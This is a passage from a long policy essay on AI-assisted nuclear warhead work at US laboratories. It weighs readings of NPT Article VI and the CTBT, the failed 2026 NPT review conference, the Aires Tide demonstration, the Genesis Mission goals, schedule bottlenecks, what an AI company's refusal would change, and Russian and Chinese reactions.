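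The ability to build warheads quickly and cheaply could also undermine the promise to make arms reductions irreversible. A country with that ability can rebuild its arsenal after reducing it, so its reductions are worth less to a rival. But the same capacity might allow it to keep fewer spare warheads, as NNSA argued in 2006. Someone applying the broad reading would therefore need to know how large a stockpile the government planned, and the government may not have decided.

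The narrow and broad readings give clearly different results for a new type of weapon. If the laboratories used AI to design one of the weapons "beyond the program of record" that Williams wants for use in a regional war, the narrow reading would still permit it. On the broad reading, the design would be a qualitative improvement and would probably give nuclear weapons a larger role, contrary to what the parties agreed in 2000 and 2010. WILPF's disarmament working group (2026) says that developing new types of weapon contradicts the "spirit and obligations" of the NPT, including Article VI. A more cautious lawyer might say that the new weapon was evidence that the government was not negotiating in good faith, but was not itself a breach.

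A supporter of the narrow reading could in principle accept that last argument, because good faith is part of the text. Someone trying to prove bad faith would look at officials' stated intentions. Williams's declaration that the era of emphasizing stockpile stewardship is over would be more useful evidence than the presence of o3 on a classified computer. A defender would answer that new weapons can persuade a rival to negotiate. That answer is much stronger when the government has made an offer the rival could accept.

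AI might still matter because it could speed up weapons design. Article VI calls for an early end to the arms race, and faster design would leave diplomats less time to limit a new weapon before it exists. That would make negotiation more urgent on either reading, but it wouldn't make a permitted weapon illegal.

### The test ban's preamble

The CTBT comes closer to mentioning warhead design in its preamble, which recognizes that ending nuclear explosions will constrain "the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" and stop the development of advanced new types. The negotiators expected a test ban to have these effects, but Article I prohibits only explosions, which is one reason India objected to the treaty in 1996.

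*The CTBT at 30* (Kimball, 2026) reports that all five nuclear-weapon states understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. They may conduct "subcritical" experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting such a reaction. When President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997, his administration listed computer modelling among the permitted activities. Running a model on Venado sets off no chain reaction, so it would not violate the CTBT even if the treaty were in force.

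The CTBT is not in force because nine countries whose ratification it needs, including the United States, Russia and China, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. But the United States has signed it, and under the usual rule, a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its "object and purpose" until it has made clear that it does not intend to join. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative asked the 2026 conference to urge all parties to respect this rule for the CTBT.

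The United States has never formally withdrawn its signature from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. One could argue that it has still made clear that it does not intend to join, because the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and the Trump administration does not support it. But in 2016 it joined the other four nuclear-weapon states in saying that a nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and in May 2026 it joined Britain and France in endorsing better ways to check that nobody conducts even the smallest test.

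Resuming explosive tests would therefore be the clearest breach of what the United States accepted when it signed. Kimball says an internal NNSA planning document from February 2026 calls for carrying out Trump's testing directive before the end of 2028, although officials have not explained what kind of test that means.

A critic might try to extend the rule to AI by arguing that, if part of the treaty's purpose was to prevent better warheads, a tool that helps laboratories improve them without testing could defeat that purpose. The argument would probably fail in any court, because the negotiators knew about simulation and did not ban it. When the United States signed the treaty, it was already spending heavily on simulation so that it could do without tests.

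The political version of the argument is stronger. In 1995, a test ban was the first item in the programme that the nuclear-weapon states accepted in return for extending the NPT indefinitely, and according to the CTBT's preamble, the ban would hold back new types of warhead. If AI allows designers to produce new types they can trust without testing, the nuclear-weapon states could comply fully with the ban and other countries would still not get the limit on new warheads they were led to expect.

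### Why the 2026 review conference failed

The NPT's parties could have addressed all this at their review conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, but they failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The immediate reason was a dispute over Iran. The last draft said that Iran must never have nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites unnamed diplomats who said the United States insisted on keeping a criticism of Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, chose not to put the draft forward for a decision.

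Mark Goodman (2026) considers the dispute over Iran decisive. He writes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, as it did in 2015 and 2022. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra 2026) traces the failure to older divisions between countries with and without nuclear weapons. Viet seems to have thought that both mattered. Oliver Meier (2026), who leads the European Leadership Network's work on nuclear disarmament, quotes him as saying that even if the parties had settled the Iran question, the nuclear-weapon states were "not ready to make progress on disarmament".

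By the last week, the draft had already lost most of its language on better warheads, so an agreement on Iran would have made little difference to anyone who objects to them.

### What the drafts said about modernization

Viet's first draft criticised the modernization and expansion of arsenals, referred to low-yield and subcritical testing, and said that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. None of this remained in the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The reference to subcritical testing probably came closest to addressing the weapons laboratories, which use results from these experiments to check their simulations.

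Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, which disagreed about almost everything else, worked together to remove specific commitments. The last draft asked them only for "constructive dialogue" that could "facilitate future arms control discussions". The later drafts also changed from urging the states to act on Article VI to calling on them to do so, which is weaker in diplomatic language.

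The choice between the two readings affects the meaning of the 2000 undertaking, in which the nuclear-weapon states promised to eliminate their arsenals. Sethi and Samudra found that these states would not reaffirm the promise. The draft merely recalled it, with the added words "in accordance with Article VI". Those words change nothing on the broad reading, but on the narrow reading they reduce a promise to eliminate weapons to a promise to talk about eliminating them. Russia also wanted to replace "total elimination" with "ultimate and complete elimination", which suggests a more distant date.

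Because the parties never adopted the draft, it does not replace what they agreed in 2000 and 2010. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six countries that press for disarmament, including Brazil, Ireland and South Africa, said it would not treat the weaker language as a new baseline. The draft also weakened the language on the test ban less than critics might have feared. Rauf complains that the negotiators deleted a passage recognizing the norm against testing, but Flatoff and Kimball point out that the final draft still called for ratification of the CTBT and for countries to continue their testing moratoriums, despite American attempts to remove this language.

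In the closing session, John Zadrozny of the US delegation said that the NPT "is called the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". This goes further than Ford, who never denied that Article VI imposes a duty, and than the American speech that opened the conference, which said that all five nuclear-weapon states have responsibilities under that article. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, replied that it was "simply wrong" for those states not to disarm and still expect others to keep their commitments under the treaty.

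Delegates from other countries sounded tired of the argument. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 3* (2026) quoted Cameroon's delegate, who compared the conference to reciting the same prayers. The delegate said that countries recite "We deplore the modernization of arsenals", nothing changes, and everyone returns five years later.

### What governments said about AI

AI came up more at the 2026 review conference than at any earlier one. Julia Elizabeth Rodríguez Acosta, a diplomat at El Salvador's mission to the UN, reviewed the statements and records of the whole review cycle for Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). In 2022, AI appeared in only a few statements and working papers. In 2026, about 26 national delegations referred to AI and other emerging technologies in the opening debate. Roughly 30 of more than 70 statements in the committee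 on disarmament also referred to them, counting those about command and control.

Most of these speakers worried about AI in command and control and wanted to keep humans in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Some mentioned benefits, such as help with verifying disarmament or inspecting civilian nuclear material. Viet's opening draft said that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons at all times until the weapons are gone, and his first revision mentioned AI by name.

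Neither passage lasted. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, compared the drafts as they appeared and found that the third revision, issued on 21 May, had dropped the language on human control and AI. It offered instead "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", as one item in a list of ways to reduce risk. (Rauf dates the deletion to the final draft a day later, but Elbahtimy was writing with the third revision in front of him.)

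Russia objected openly, saying that the reference to human control was unnecessary. In 2025, the United States, Britain and France joined Russia in voting against a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control in the UN's disarmament committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The resolution passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The three Western governments had told an NPT meeting in 2023 that humans should stay in control, so they presumably objected to the resolution's wording or to negotiating on the subject, rather than to the principle.

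No government seems to have raised AI in warhead design. Rodríguez Acosta's list of the AI topics that governments discussed, which runs from command and control to peaceful uses, does not include it. She says that in 2025 several groups of countries spoke about AI in "nuclear weapons" as well as in command and control, and one of them may have meant warhead design. Some of the 2026 negotiations were also held in private. Still, if a government had made a serious complaint about Los Alamos or Livermore, she would very likely have recorded it in a study of this kind.

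Diplomats could have known about the laboratories' AI work when they stayed silent, because OpenAI and Los Alamos had announced their agreement fifteen months earlier and the Genesis Mission was public. In its speech, China attacked a country that was spending "trillions of dollars in nuclear modernization", clearly meaning the United States, but did not mention AI. However, Williams's essay on the Aires Tide test vehicle did not appear until September, and diplomats who had read only OpenAI's announcement might have thought the company was at Los Alamos to secure nuclear materials.

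There may also be a legal reason. A government that thinks Article VI forbids new warheads can already object to every modernization programme on that ground, and the designers' use of AI would not strengthen the objection. In command and control, by contrast, AI creates a problem that did not exist before.

An earlier draft, which the parties failed to adopt in 2022, might have covered the laboratories without naming them. It would have asked the parties to refrain from any actions involving disruptive new technologies that could increase nuclear risks, according to King's College London's *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*. A critic could have argued that AI-assisted warhead design was such an action, and the United States would have answered that it reduces the risk.

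The most useful proposal lost in 2026 may have been procedural. The third revision would have given each nuclear-weapon state a session at future review conferences to answer questions about its national report, and the UN would have circulated the questions in advance. A country such as Ireland or Mexico could have asked the United States whether it uses AI to design new types of warhead, and under which reading of Article VI it considers that lawful. The United States could have declined to answer, but only in front of the other parties. Rauf says the final draft moved these discussions into private. The parties then failed to adopt the document.

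Rodríguez Acosta suggests a working group on emerging technologies or, since that may be too ambitious, regular sessions on the subject at existing NPT meetings. She wants them to cover all three parts of the treaty's work, so warheads could be discussed under disarmament. The next preparatory meeting is not until 2028.

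## Whether AI speeds the making of new warheads

Critics who fear that AI will feed an arms race and officials who hope it will deter one both assume that AI makes warhead work much faster. The public evidence for this is thin. NNSA has finished one demonstration, the Aires Tide flight test vehicle, and the Department of Energy has published a list of goals. Government auditors have reported for years on why warhead programmes run late, and many of the reasons, such as unfinished buildings and late missiles, are unrelated to the speed of design.

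### Aires Tide

Aires Tide, a metal cone 11 feet tall, measures the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*. Engineers need such measurements to work out what a warhead's parts must withstand. Sandia calls the vehicle, which is not a warhead, a "concept demonstrator" that is not meant for production.

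In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Daniel Turner, who led Sandia's part of the project, said the team connected the AI to the simulation programs that engineers already used. An engineer could then ask for a structure that held the payload in a certain place without letting it overheat, and the AI would run the simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Turner suggested that engineers would otherwise spend 99% of their time setting up such runs. The team also used AI to decide where to put sensors and other components. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes the lab's contribution as payload optimization, modelling and simulation.

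SIGNAL Media lists "OpenAI Version 3" among the tools, which presumably means o3, the model OpenAI delivered to Los Alamos. This is the clearest public sign that the commercial model Williams did not name came from OpenAI.

According to Sandia, the laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026. The process would normally take about two years, so this was 4.8 times faster. NNSA says the product was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Neither has published a cost in dollars. A sevenfold gain would imply that the usual time is about three years. Los Alamos National Laboratory said it took that long to prepare another flight test, with a new payload, vehicle and rocket. NNSA may have been comparing the work with a project like that, or it may have counted only the manufacturing.

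The flights came after the five months. On 19 May Sandia dropped a half-scale version from a balloon at an Army test site in Utah. NNSA reports two successful drops that month from 32,000 feet, without mentioning the scale, but the engineers told SIGNAL Media that both vehicles were smaller versions and that they recovered only one. None of these accounts describes a flight by the full-size vehicle, which NNSA displayed in Washington in June. The drops were also much gentler than a warhead's re-entry. Even with no air to slow it, an object falling from 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 metres a second, while a warhead from a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at around 7 kilometres a second.

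It is hard to know how much of the speed came from AI. Some of it came from a large 3D printer, which made the body's seven nested pieces at the same time in less than six days. Aires Tide was also the flagship of a presidential programme, so its engineers probably waited less than usual for computers and approvals. Turner said that one of the main difficulties was getting the sites to share their design files, which is an organisational problem.

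The laboratories were also getting faster before they had frontier models. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2023) reported that better simulation had allowed it to study whether existing warheads could fly on new delivery systems in 60 days, instead of several months or years. Los Alamos launched a rocket in June 2025 as part of an effort to make flight tests cheaper and more frequent (Gibson, *Fine-tuning flight testing*). To isolate the effect of AI, NNSA would have to give another team the same printer and the same priority but no AI model. It has published no such comparison.

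On the other hand, o3 came out in April 2025, and a newer model might do considerably better. The engineers were also learning the method as they went, so a second vehicle could take less time.

Williams compared the achievement to the Manhattan Project, according to Fox News' *Trump admin unveils 11-foot-tall, AI-designed nuclear test flight vehicle* (2026). The comparison is generous, since the Manhattan Project produced a working bomb, while the Aires Tide team did not design a nuclear package, certify a weapon or make anything in quantity. Sandia more carefully says only that the vehicle represents "the possibility of a future" in which engineers create new weapons systems faster and more cheaply.

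### The Genesis goals

Of the seven Genesis challenges that Scientific American linked to nuclear weapons and national security, only four are about making or maintaining American weapons. The other three concern threats from elsewhere. One aims to help emergency teams respond to a nuclear or radiological incident within hours of detecting it, rather than days. Another would trace nuclear material to its source more quickly, and the third would look for signs that someone is diverting material or building a bomb.

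The four weapons challenges appear in the Department of Energy's original list from February 2026, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*. The department wants to digitise eight decades of nuclear records, including the results of old weapons tests, with a tenth of the manual cataloguing. It wants AI to schedule and help run experiments at its crowded research facilities, but gives no numerical target. It hopes to cut planning and documentation time at hazardous plants by more than half. The most ambitious challenge would connect the laboratories that design weapons with the factories that build them, so that new weapons reach the military in an unspecified "fraction of the traditional time and cost".

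An eighth challenge, which Scientific American did not include, concerns materials for "strategic deterrence". AI agents would devise and test new methods of purifying plutonium, which the department expects to cut development from months to days. Adding this challenge brings the number of weapons challenges to five. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, counted three that concern weapons and deterrence, so the total depends on which challenges are classed as weapons work.

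Most of the numerical targets cover small parts of a weapons programme. Halving the time staff spend on safety documents would be useful, but a building that is waiting for equipment would not open any sooner. Even if a better purification method took only days to develop, a plant would still have to install it and show that it was safe before using it to purify plutonium.

The Department of Energy expanded its list of Genesis Mission challenges from 26 to 33 in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*. One of the new challenges covers the design of weapon components and complete systems, both conventional and nuclear. The department's updated list, *Genesis Mission*, says this will compress development "from years to months". AI agents would set up simulations, plan tests and pick out the results that most need an expert's attention.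 The Pentagon is a partner and expects to put more than $1.3 billion into Genesis as a whole in the next fiscal year.

The department does not say whether "months" refers to a single component or a whole warhead, or at which stage of the work the count begins. It also calls large metal castings and forgings a "key bottleneck". AI might help design castings that are easier to make, but foundries would still have to produce them.

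The Institute for Progress's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* summarised one of the original aims as "deploying more and better nuclear weapons". "Better" is fair, and "faster" would be too, but the department did not set a goal of having more weapons.

### Where the years go

Williams acknowledges that the development of thermonuclear warheads is "measured in years". NNSA and the Pentagon take each one through formal phases described by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Officials first compare possible designs and their costs, then choose one and prepare a fuller estimate of its cost and schedule. The laboratories begin development engineering only after this, completing the detailed design and testing the parts. The factories then prepare their production lines, build a first unit, and begin full production. A warhead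 that reuses a design already in the stockpile goes through much the same steps.

The W93, the submarine warhead that Los Alamos is designing, is the best current example. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* calls it the first new nuclear weapon under development in nearly 30 years. NNSA began comparing designs in 2022. Development engineering was due to start in October 2026 and production in the mid-2030s, at an estimated cost of $20.9 billion to $24.8 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Finds Issues with Program Management of Nuclear Warheads*. The process would take about 13 years.

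AI could help with parts of this, such as flight testing. Sandia launched a small research rocket to find out how much the W93 would vibrate during re-entry, and used the data to check its simulations. If the laboratories could build vehicles like Aires Tide quickly and cheaply, they could fly such tests earlier and more often, and find mistakes before they became expensive to fix. This is probably the most direct way Aires Tide could speed up work on a real warhead.

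Designers cannot control other delays. According to GAO, NNSA made important design decisions about the W87-1, a warhead for land-based missiles, from 2010 until the government paused the programme in 2014. Work restarted in fiscal 2019. A faster design tool would not have shortened that pause. The warhead also depends on the Air Force's new Sentinel missile, which is far over budget and behind schedule. Air Force officials told GAO that they expected hardware delays that could push back flight tests by a year or more.

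A third programme, the W80-4 warhead for a new cruise missile, fell about two years behind schedule before the laboratories had frontier models. Defense Daily's *Two-Year Delay For First LRSO Warhead* reports that NNSA moved the first unit from fiscal 2025 to the end of fiscal 2027 but said it would still deliver the warheads to the Air Force on time. NNSA's management was also part of the problem. GAO found that the agency had no formal process for identifying the technologies most critical to its warhead programmes, and recommended that it develop one.

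### The wait for plutonium pits

Both the W87-1 and the W93 need new pits, and the United States can make very few. Congress required NNSA to produce at least 10 in fiscal 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether NNSA had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to answer, citing classification. In April 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" production (Salem 2026, in *EnergySec*). The government still wants 80 pits a year by 2030.

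It planned to make most of those 80 at a second plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. But that plant will not be complete until September 2035 and will cost more than $22 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. To reach 80 by 2030, Los Alamos would have to go far beyond its own target of 30, and it is already late in installing the equipment to meet that target. It fell behind because managers put their resources into finishing the first pit for the W87-1, and because the laboratory had trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium.

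Other NNSA construction is also late and over budget. In a February 2026 audit, GAO found that combined delays on the agency's major projects under construction had grown from 9 years in 2023 to 30 years by June 2025, and cost overruns from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion. GAO also reports that many of the science facilities used for stockpile stewardship are decades old, so the laboratories may be unable to carry out experiments as fast as a model can generate ideas for them.

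One of these problems is the lack of a single master schedule for all of NNSA's plutonium work. GAO recommended one in 2020, and the agency had still not written it by December 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). GAO explains that NNSA was waiting for officials to approve the cost and schedule of each project first. A model could help combine thousands of tasks from different sites, but NNSA would still have to wait for those approvals.

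AI may help more once the factories are running. Livermore has built a system that uses cameras and AI to inspect 3D-printed parts layer by layer, and has tried it on a full-size component too large for the usual X-ray scan. If such a system catches a fault during printing, staff can stop and start again instead of throwing away a finished part. The laboratory says the system could reduce the time and labour of inspection, but has not said by how much.

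The shortage of pits matters less for weapons that reuse old ones, and some of the weapons that worry arms control scholars may do so. The Pentagon announced a low-yield version of an existing submarine warhead in February 2018, and NNSA finished the first one a year later. NNSA finished the first B61-13 bomb in May 2025, 19 months after the government announced it. Both were adapted from existing weapons. These projects moved quickly without frontier models because officials had decided to build the weapons and the factories were ready. NNSA's Rapid Capabilities Team, which hopes to provide two new weapons by 2028, will probably have to work the same way. When parts are already available, design and testing take up more of the schedule, so AI could make a bigger difference.

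### A worked example

How much time faster design would save depends on how much of a warhead's schedule goes to design. Official schedules do not separate design from the rest of development, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose a new warhead takes 15 years, with three for design, five for qualification (tests and analysis showing that the parts meet their requirements) and seven for preparing factories and starting production. If AI makes design five times faster, design takes 0.6 years and the whole programme is 2.4 years, or 16%, shorter.

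A better AI would save little more time. Even if design took no time, the programme would still last 12 years. Speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part originally took, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

Now suppose that AI also cuts qualification time by 30% and production time by 20%. These percentage cuts are much smaller than the one in design, but they apply to longer stages.

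| Stage | Years without AI | Faster design only | All three stages faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Qualification | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Production | 7 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Total | 15 | 12.6 | 9.7 |

The programme now saves 5.3 years, or about 35%, and more than half of the saving comes from the two later stages. Evidence about inspection, safety reviews and factory work is therefore more useful than another impressive design for judging how much AI is speeding up the making of warheads.

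The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If design took six of the 15 years, the same fivefold improvement would save 4.8 years, or 32%. The saving could also be zero, because real stages overlap, and if the factory cannot supply pits until a certain date, designers who finish early will have to wait. A designer's early mistake can cause years of trouble in a factory, so a model that helps designers avoid parts that are hard to make might save more time in production than in design. That is the purpose of the Genesis challenge on connecting design and production.

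The Rapid Capabilities Team wants to field weapons in three to five years. If the hypothetical programme had to finish in five years and design took 0.6 years, the time for everything else would have to fall from 12 years to 4.4, a cut of 63%. Nothing NNSA has published about Aires Tide suggests that AI could achieve that cut for a warhead that needs new pits and new factories. The team is more likely to meet its schedule by choosing weapons that don't need them.

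The example also leaves out the wider choice of designs that AI could give the government, which may matter more to a rival. If each design takes a fifth of the time, the same staff could study five designs instead of one and keep the best of them ready for a president who wanted a new weapon. The first warhead would not arrive much sooner, but planners in Moscow or Beijing could reasonably worry about the wider choice even if they knew from GAO reports that the buildings are late.

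### Certifying warheads without nuclear tests

Before a new or altered warhead enters the stockpile, the laboratories must certify, without a nuclear test, that it will work. Scientists estimate how far each important part of the warhead's performance is from failure, and how wrong that estimate could be. They are confident if this margin is much larger than the uncertainty. Experiments and records of old tests keep the uncertainty small for familiar designs.

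Defenders of the laboratories say better simulations help arms control because they make a nuclear test less likely. Critics object that the same simulations let the United States improve its warheads without testing. Both are right. Both effects come from the ability to predict how a warhead will behave, so the government can't get one without the other.

Another worry is that AI could suggest designs that differ greatly from anything the laboratories have tested. A model trained on past results is usually more reliable for familiar cases than for unfamiliar ones, so it may be least able to predict whether such a design will work. Someone may then ask for a test to find out.

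This problem came up before frontier models existed. In the mid-2000s NNSA proposed a Reliable Replacement Warhead, which it meant to certify without testing. In 2007 it chose Livermore's design over one from Los Alamos, partly because Livermore's was closer to a design the laboratory had already tested, which left less uncertainty about certifying it. JASON, a panel of independent scientists who advise the government, still concluded that NNSA had more work to do before it could be sure of certifying the warhead. Congress then stopped funding it.

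AI could change this balance in either direction. If the laboratories digitise their old test records as planned, designers may discover that a seemingly new idea resembles something their predecessors tested in the 1960s. They could then change more without a new test. But AI may also make unusual designs so easy to generate that the laboratories end up with more candidates they cannot certify. Requiring every design to stay within the range of past tests would reduce that risk, but it would not address the objections of critics who oppose new warheads altogether.

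### American testing policy

The United States may also test for reasons unrelated to certification. On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". The statement was confusing because NNSA, not the Pentagon, is responsible for nuclear explosive tests, and the military already test-flies its missiles without live warheads. Three days later Wright said that the planned tests were "noncritical explosions", meaning tests of a weapon's other parts without a nuclear explosion.

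The government has not clearly settled the question since then. Scientific American reported in mid-2026 that new data for the Genesis Mission would not come from nuclear tests, "at least for now". Yet the internal NNSA document that Kimball described gave the agency almost three years to carry out the president's directive. The agency has previously said it would need two to three years to prepare a fully instrumented nuclear test. The similar timelines may be a coincidence, and officials could satisfy the directive with more missile flights or subcritical experiments.

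Trump justified his order by pointing to other countries, and did not say that American warheads might fail. Better AI would therefore do little to remove his reason for wanting tests. It might still affect the decision, because a president who wants to match a rival will find it harder to justify an explosion if the laboratory directors say they would learn little from it. But AI could also help the laboratories learn more from each test, which supporters of testing could cite as a reason to go ahead.

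### What a company's refusal would change

If OpenAI no longer wanted its models to help with new warheads, it could not remotely switch off the o3 model at Los Alamos, because the laboratory holds the weights. It could end the licence and ask for the weights back, or refuse to supply newer models. The laboratory might then turn to another company, and at least some of those that already supply the Pentagon's classified networks would probably be willing to provide a model.

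NNSA could also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI published two in August 2025, under a licence that does not forbid weapons work. Laboratory staff can retrain such a model on classified data and remove its restrictions on discussing nuclear weapons, without telling the developer. They would have a somewhat weaker model if the best open one was behind the best commercial one, and would have to do more of the engineering themselves.

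The laboratories have plenty of experience building specialised AI tools. In 2019, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set up a project called Vidya to build machine-learning tools from open-source software, partly to make design more efficient and to support decisions about the stockpile. The same year, a Livermore physicist began combining AI with the physics of shock waves. His project now has members from all three weapons laboratories and uses AI agents to design targets for fusion experiments, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*. NNSA helps fund it. The laboratories added the general-purpose language model to this work later, so they would still have the specialised tools if a company withdrew its model.

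The worked example gives a rough idea of the delay. If OpenAI's model makes design five times faster and the next best makes it four times faster, losing OpenAI's would lengthen design from 0.6 years to 0.75. This would add about eight weeks to a programme of more than 12 years, plus any time the laboratory spends on switching. If every leading company refused and the laboratories could only double their speed using open models and their own tools, design would take 1.5 years. That is almost 11 months longer than with OpenAI's model, but still a smaller setback than the delays at Savannah River.

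These numbers probably understate the effect of a joint refusal. The leading companies employ many of the people who know how to make the newest models work well, and some of OpenAI's researchers have security clearances to advise the laboratories. Without that help, the gap could widen each year. A refusal by several companies might also lead Congress to ask what the laboratories want the models for, or encourage engineers elsewhere to object. But the companies would have to keep refusing even though a rival that agreed to supply the models could win the contract. The government could also try to force them to supply the models under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

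A company that keeps supplying a laboratory can ask for conditions on how its model is used. It has more bargaining power before it delivers the weights, and less if NNSA thinks a competitor will agree to everything. But the laboratories regularly want newer models, so the company can negotiate again with each release.

Many abolitionists would refuse to help design a warhead even if they knew that refusing would delay it by only eight weeks. They think this work is wrong even if someone else is willing to do it. Companies have trouble using the small delay as a defence. OpenAI has called this use of its models "highly consequential", so it cannot easily argue that the laboratory would have managed almost as well without them.

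## How Russia, China and other states read it

There is little public sign that Russia and China see AI in the weapons laboratories as escalation, as critics warn they may. No Russian official appears to have complained openly about OpenAI's model at Los Alamos, the Genesis Mission or Aires Tide, and the Russian press gave Aires Tide a few neutral paragraphs. Negotiators have discussed AI mainly in connection with command and control. Russia and China decided on the weapons they are now adding before any American laboratory had a frontier model.

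None of this proves that they are unconcerned, since governments do not announce everything that worries them. But it weakens the case for describing a hostile reaction as a fact rather than a forecast.

### What officials have said

The closest Russia has come to an official comment predates the partnerships. At a Moscow conference in June 2024, someone asked Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister in charge of arms control, whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of AI competition. *Moscow nuclear ready for AI era* (The Sun, Malaysia, 2024) reports that he said it could. Reuters quoted him as saying that Russia had done enough work on deterrence in recent years "to ensure our own security for decades to come". The question was about AI in general, and a diplomat would probably give this answer whatever he thought.

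At the NPT review conference, China attacked American spending on modernization without mentioning AI. Its 2025 white paper on arms control appeared three days after Trump launched the Genesis Mission, too early to respond to it. Chinese officials or military writers may have said more in Chinese-language journals that few foreigners read, so the lack of a well-known complaint is weaker evidence of China's views than of Russia's.

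Russia's silence is significant because its officials regularly comment on American weapons. In 2020 the State Department published a paper arguing that the new low-yield warhead for submarine missiles "reduces the risk of nuclear war". The Russian Foreign Ministry rejected the argument within days and warned that any use of the weapon against Russia would bring all-out nuclear retaliation, as The Times of Israel reported. Russian officials also object to weapons that are still in development. The Moscow Times' *Development of New U.S. Weapons Technology Could Have 'Apocalyptic Consequences'* quotes Ryabkov's objections to Prompt Global Strike, an American plan for fast conventional missiles, which the United States was still developing at the time.

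Russia responded even faster on nuclear testing. Six days after Trump posted about nuclear tests on social media in October 2025, President Putin told officials to prepare proposals on whether Russia should get ready to test too. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov then said Russia would respond in kind if any nuclear power conducted a test, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Nothing similar followed OpenAI's announcement or Williams's essay.

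Moscow's silence about the laboratories' AI is evidence that it isn't alarmed, but there is still a substantial chance that it is. As a rough calculation, suppose an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, and that an alarmed Russia would stay silent 40% of the time and an unconcerned one 95% of the time. The silence then lowers the chance that Russia is alarmed from 50% to about 30%. These figures are guesses, but any reasonable ones give a similar result.

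An alarmed government might stay silent for several reasons. Its own laboratories may be using AI, so a complaint would invite questions about them. Its intelligence services may be watching Los Alamos closely and prefer not to say what they know. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, but Stalin's government said nothing about this in public.

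### Aires Tide in the Russian press

State media offer weaker evidence than official statements, but they show what Russian editors thought worth reporting. The state broadcaster RT (2026) covered Aires Tide on the day NNSA announced it, in a short summary of the Fox News story. RT said the technology should help speed up the development and maintenance of the American arsenal, and quoted no Russian official or expert. The news site Lenta.ru (2026) published much the same report a few hours later.

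RT and Lenta.ru both ran headlines saying that the United States had tested a new flying vehicle "for nuclear tests". This is misleading because Aires Tide has nothing to do with nuclear explosions. The mistake probably came from Fox's phrase "nuclear test flight vehicle", which is easy to misread. RT's text describes the vehicle correctly, but Lenta.ru's says the vehicle is meant to check nuclear charges. Someone who read only the headlines could have concluded that the United States was preparing to resume nuclear tests, which Russia has promised to answer.

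The episode shows that a demonstration meant to impress rivals with American speed can reach them as a different and more alarming message, although a professional analyst in Moscow would read NNSA's announcement rather than Lenta.ru.

Neither site called Aires Tide an escalation. Both ended with background about NATO. RT mentioned reports that the United States might base nuclear-capable aircraft in more European countries, and Lenta.ru quoted the American defence secretary urging the alliance to toughen up. The editors evidently expected readers to connect the vehicle with American forces in Europe rather than with AI.

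### AI at the negotiating table

At the NPT review conference, Russia was the only country that opposed the draft's language on AI in command and control, and the final draft left it out. Rauf says Russia had insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless". Russia may have been protecting its own systems, since it might otherwise be expected to welcome limits on American AI if it saw that AI as a growing nuclear threat. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and now works at Sandia, mentions Perimeter. Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", is a Soviet-built system that could help order a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed Russia's leaders. Russian diplomats might not want to discuss how much of it is automatic.

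The 2025 vote on AI in the UN's disarmament committee is also weak evidence of a quarrel between the great powers. Russia and the United States both voted against the resolution. Whatever they think of each other's AI, neither wanted the General Assembly to take up the subject. The resolution covered only command and control, so the votes don't show where states stand on AI in warhead design. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the TPNW's parties also kept to command and control in their December 2026 warning.

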